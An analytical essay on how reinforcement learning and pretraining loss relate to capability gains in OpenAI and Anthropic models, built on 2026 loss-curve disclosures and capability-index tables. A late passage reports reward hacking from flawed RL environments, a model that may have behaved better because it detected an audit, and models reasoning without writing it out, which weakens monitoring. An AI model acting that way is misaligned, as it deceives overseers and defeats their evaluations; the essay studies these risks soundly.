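In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total to train, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later confirmed that this total includes RL, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Fable and Mythos, could have used more.

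This total limits how much RL those models can have received. If pretraining took 10²⁵ operations, Ord's rough figure for models in 2025, RL took at most nine times as many. If pretraining took more, the limit on RL is lower.

### The forecast a year later

Ord expected that a further tenfold increase in RL might bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. In the preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025), he also predicted that most future gains from RL would require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

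The evidence on cost mostly supports him. If the SemiAnalysis estimate is even roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic passed parity some time ago.

RL compute can no longer grow much faster than a company's total compute budget. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If RL's share and the price of compute stay the same, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months at Anthropic and 25 at OpenAI. By comparison, OpenAI increased its RL compute tenfold in the seven months between o1 and o3.

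Ord went further in his conclusion, writing that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He later told a reader that one sentence in this passage came across more strongly than he had intended. The argument also looks weaker now, because it assumed that pretraining had stalled, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published curves in which pretraining loss continues to fall.

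McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, and says the amount of compute is a poorer guide to progress than outsiders expect. Ord's estimate holds the training method fixed, so it can't include gains from better algorithms. It can be right about the return on extra compute and still badly underestimate how much models will improve.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links faster progress to RL. The best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the speedup roughly coincided with developers' turn to reasoning models. But much of that growth came while RL was still cheap, so it is little evidence of what happens once RL costs as much as pre-training.

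The 2026 releases don't show whether Ord's exchange rate still holds, because new models usually combine changes to pretraining, algorithms, RL and answer length. OpenAI evidently still considers RL worthwhile, since it restarted a large run for future versions of Astra in August. To test the rate, a developer could save copies of one model during such a run and compare their scores at the same answer length. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this with models they already have.

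## Pretraining loss and capability in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and in December Anthropic did the same for Claude. These figures, which AI companies rarely share, make it possible to compare RL with better pretraining in the most capable models. In 2024 and early 2025, RL with long reasoning improved OpenAI's models more than a larger pretraining run did. Pretraining has advanced much faster since early 2026, but broad measures of capability haven't risen any faster.

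Both disclosures are part of a debate about slowing AI development until safety research catches up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for RL.

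### Loss and the capability index

Pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is calculated from the probabilities a base model gives to the tokens of a text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that word after reading the first three. If the probability is 40%, the loss is 0.92. The published loss is the average over all tokens. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.5% for the right token, and a loss of 0.761 to 46.7%.

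OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff explaining that the code has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic measures loss on its own text and in its own units. OpenAI's figures run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.732 for an unreleased model, and Anthropic's from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because some text is easier to predict and a model that splits text into longer tokens has more to guess at each one. Anthropic's lower figures therefore don't show that Claude is better at predicting text.

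Kaplan measured capability with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scale has no natural unit, but Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training gain about 6 points a year. The original index and Anthropic's version give o1 nearly the same score (142.7 and 142.5) but differ by about two points on o3 (147.1 and 149), so a gap of a point or two means little.

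### GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5

GPT-4o answers without the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 was a larger pretraining effort. Faisal and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), report these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
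| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, pretraining loss barely changed, but the score rose by 22 points. At the pace of models without reasoning training, that gain would have taken more than three and a half years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to RL. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scores only 10 points higher, which is 5.5 points below even o1.

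The three Claude models also have almost the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Most of that gain, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

OpenAI hasn't published the cost of o3's RL or GPT-4.5's pretraining, but Ord's figures allow a rough comparison. By his figures, o3's RL used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, and half a GPT generation, such as the step to GPT-4.5, takes about ten times as much pretraining compute. If GPT-4o's pretraining counts as 1 unit, o3's RL took 0.1 units, while GPT-4.5 took 9 extra units of pretraining for less than half the gain. RL would still have been the cheaper way to improve the model even if each of its operations took ten times as much GPU time as a pretraining operation.

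### What else differed

Reasoning models use more compute for every answer, and the index doesn't limit that compute. On competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. If o3 is the same size as GPT-4o and its answers are about as long as R1's, each one takes about 12 times the compute of a GPT-4o answer. GPT-4.5 would need 12 times as many parameters per token as GPT-4o to use that much compute per answer. Heavy use could therefore cancel some or all of the saving on training, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much without knowing the models' sizes.

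RL was also only part of what changed between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI taught o3 to use tools, and *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes reasoning training as a mixture of RL on automatically graded problems and fine-tuning on high-quality data. The group also points out that OpenAI keeps secret which models share a base. The nearly identical losses suggest, but don't prove, that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have the same base or very similar ones.

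GPT-4.5 didn't get the same RL as o3. According to its system card (OpenAI, 2025), its post-training combined some new techniques with fine-tuning and RL from human feedback similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned at the launch that it wasn't a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks", as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o is therefore a fairly good test of what more pretraining adds by itself. But GPT-4.5's score of 137 is weak evidence of what its base model could have achieved with reasoning training.

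The index may also undervalue GPT-4.5. OpenAI said the model had broader general knowledge, followed prompts with more nuance and was more creative. Benchmarks measure knowledge well enough but measure creativity and tact poorly. A buyer who wants a writing assistant may therefore care little about the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

### Pretraining in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the unreleased model, whose loss is lower still. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since widened its estimate to between four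 and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and credits nearly all of the improvement between them to post-training and reasoning. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761.

Pachocki links this fall in loss to new abilities. According to the overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace since February, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year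 and a half.

A lower loss doesn't have to come from a larger model. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would show how much compute each improvement took. Kaplan, like McCandlish, credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The 2026 figures are therefore good evidence that pretraining has improved, but weaker evidence that adding parameters improved it.

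In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project largely accept the curve as accurate and call the acceleration remarkable. They also repeat Pachocki's caveat that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Even a perfect model couldn't predict every token, so the loss has a floor, and the value of a given reduction depends on how low that floor is. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but less than a quarter if it is 0.3.

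Part of the bend may come from the measurements. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, they are harder to predict, so the chart understates progress before 2026. That would make the earlier line too flat, but it wouldn't explain the fall since February. Ord worries that the whole shape could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

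### Catching up after two slow years

The speedup also has a fairly mundane possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw isn't certain but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

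If gw is right, a company that hadn't stalled should have sped up less, and Anthropic's curve fits that prediction. Its loss fell from 0.279 in June 2024 to 0.250 in April 2026, and then to 0.225 in November if we include an unreleased model. The later fall was nearly three times as fast as the earlier one, compared with seven times as fast at OpenAI. Without the unreleased model, the later fall is about half as large. METR also finds Anthropic's acceleration less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

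A company can release a backlog of improvements only once. If that explains OpenAI's fast progress, its loss will probably fall more slowly in 2027 unless new advances arrive as quickly as Pachocki thinks they might.

### Falling loss and steady scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarises, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible reason. A model can score higher on a benchmark because it has a lower pretraining loss or because it uses additional output tokens better, and OpenAI's models have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

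This fits OpenAI's history. From GPT-4o to o3, the models learned to use long answers while the loss stayed the same, and in 2026 the loss fell quickly. If progress in using long answers slowed then, the scores could have kept rising at a steady rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports, and nobody has yet separately measured how well the models use long answers. Until someone does, the sevenfold acceleration in loss shouldn't count as a sevenfold acceleration in what pretraining adds to capability.

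Anthropic's 2026 models also show how loosely the two measures move together:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost no change in loss. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points, and its loss fell more than five times as much as Fable 5.1's had. The unreleased model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. RL and other post-training were probably still adding several points at a time in 2026, even as pretraining improved. The model with the lowest loss also had the highest score, so there is no reason in these figures to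 think that pretraining has stopped mattering.

### Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025

People disagree about why the scores of Anthropic's models on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. Many credit coding agents that speed up the company's research. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with comments up to late 2026, suggests instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

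Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that the industry-wide speedup in 2024 was a speedup at OpenAI, with no equivalent at Anthropic until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, whereas OpenAI might be expected to have sped up twice if coding agents had caused a second, general acceleration. People attributed the first speedup to reasoning models, and nostalgebraist sees no reason to explain the second differently.

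Another commenter, dprkay (2026), puts more weight on model size in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores and found that the scores fit a one-time jump with the larger Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay attributes the faster progress to Anthropic using Mythos in its own work.

The loss figures don't clearly support either view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained 7.6 points from reasoning training and other changes in February 2025, so Anthropic was already using RL by then, though perhaps not on a large scale. Between that model and Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250, a larger proportional fall than from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Better pretraining therefore probably contributed to the acceleration, even if nostalgebraist is right that the timing points to RL.

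### A limit on pretraining alone

Kaplan uses the comparison mainly to argue against a limit based only on loss. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. In Kaplan's view, a model with a low loss has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a higher loss may have it too. He expects that developers under such a limit would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper base models.

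Kaplan thinks this could produce less trustworthy models. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and a flawed reward in any of them can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. As early evidence, he cites an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

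But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it detected the audit. Better pretraining also makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but still considers unlimited RL the greater risk.

### The missing combination

For the choice between RL and a larger model, the most useful missing result is a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's RL:

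| | GPT-4o's pretraining | GPT-4.5's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Without o3's RL | 127 | 137 |
| With o3's RL | 149 | Unknown |

If the two gains add together, the missing model would score 159. A higher score would mean RL achieves more on a better base, as it did in the chess experiments. A lower score would mean RL and pretraining partly supply the same abilities, so a developer who has paid for one should expect less from the other. A fair test would also compare the models at several answer lengths, to separate the effect of RL from the cost of longer reasoning.

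GPT-5.5 is the OpenAI model closest to GPT-4.5 in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, and it is far more capable, so a base model with that loss can support much better performance than GPT-4.5 showed. But GPT-5.5 came much later, after OpenAI had improved its RL and other training, so we can't infer from it how much o3's recipe would have improved GPT-4.5 in 2025.

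Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 come closer to a controlled comparison because they have different bases but went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower and its score is 2.0 points higher, though o3's scores on the two versions of the index differ by about as much. If both models received similar amounts of RL, this suggests that a slightly better base still helps a little after RL. Scores from before RL would be needed to tell how much RL added to each base and whether it added more to the better one.
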